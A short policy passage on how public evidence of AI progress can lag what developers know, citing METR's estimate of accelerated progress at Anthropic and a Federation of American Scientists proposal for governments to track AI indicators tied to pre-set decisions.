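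Public evidence can lag behind what developers know. As late as August, IFP reported that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, drawing on models that the company had not released. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to track a few indicators, including how quickly people adopt AI, how long it can work without help, and how much AI research it does. It also wants governments to link these indicators to decisions in advance.

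Such indicators will often be imprecise. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace of progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If the whole field moved that fast, a safeguard that engineers expected to need in two years at the old pace would have to be ready in about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, or in eight months at 3 times.
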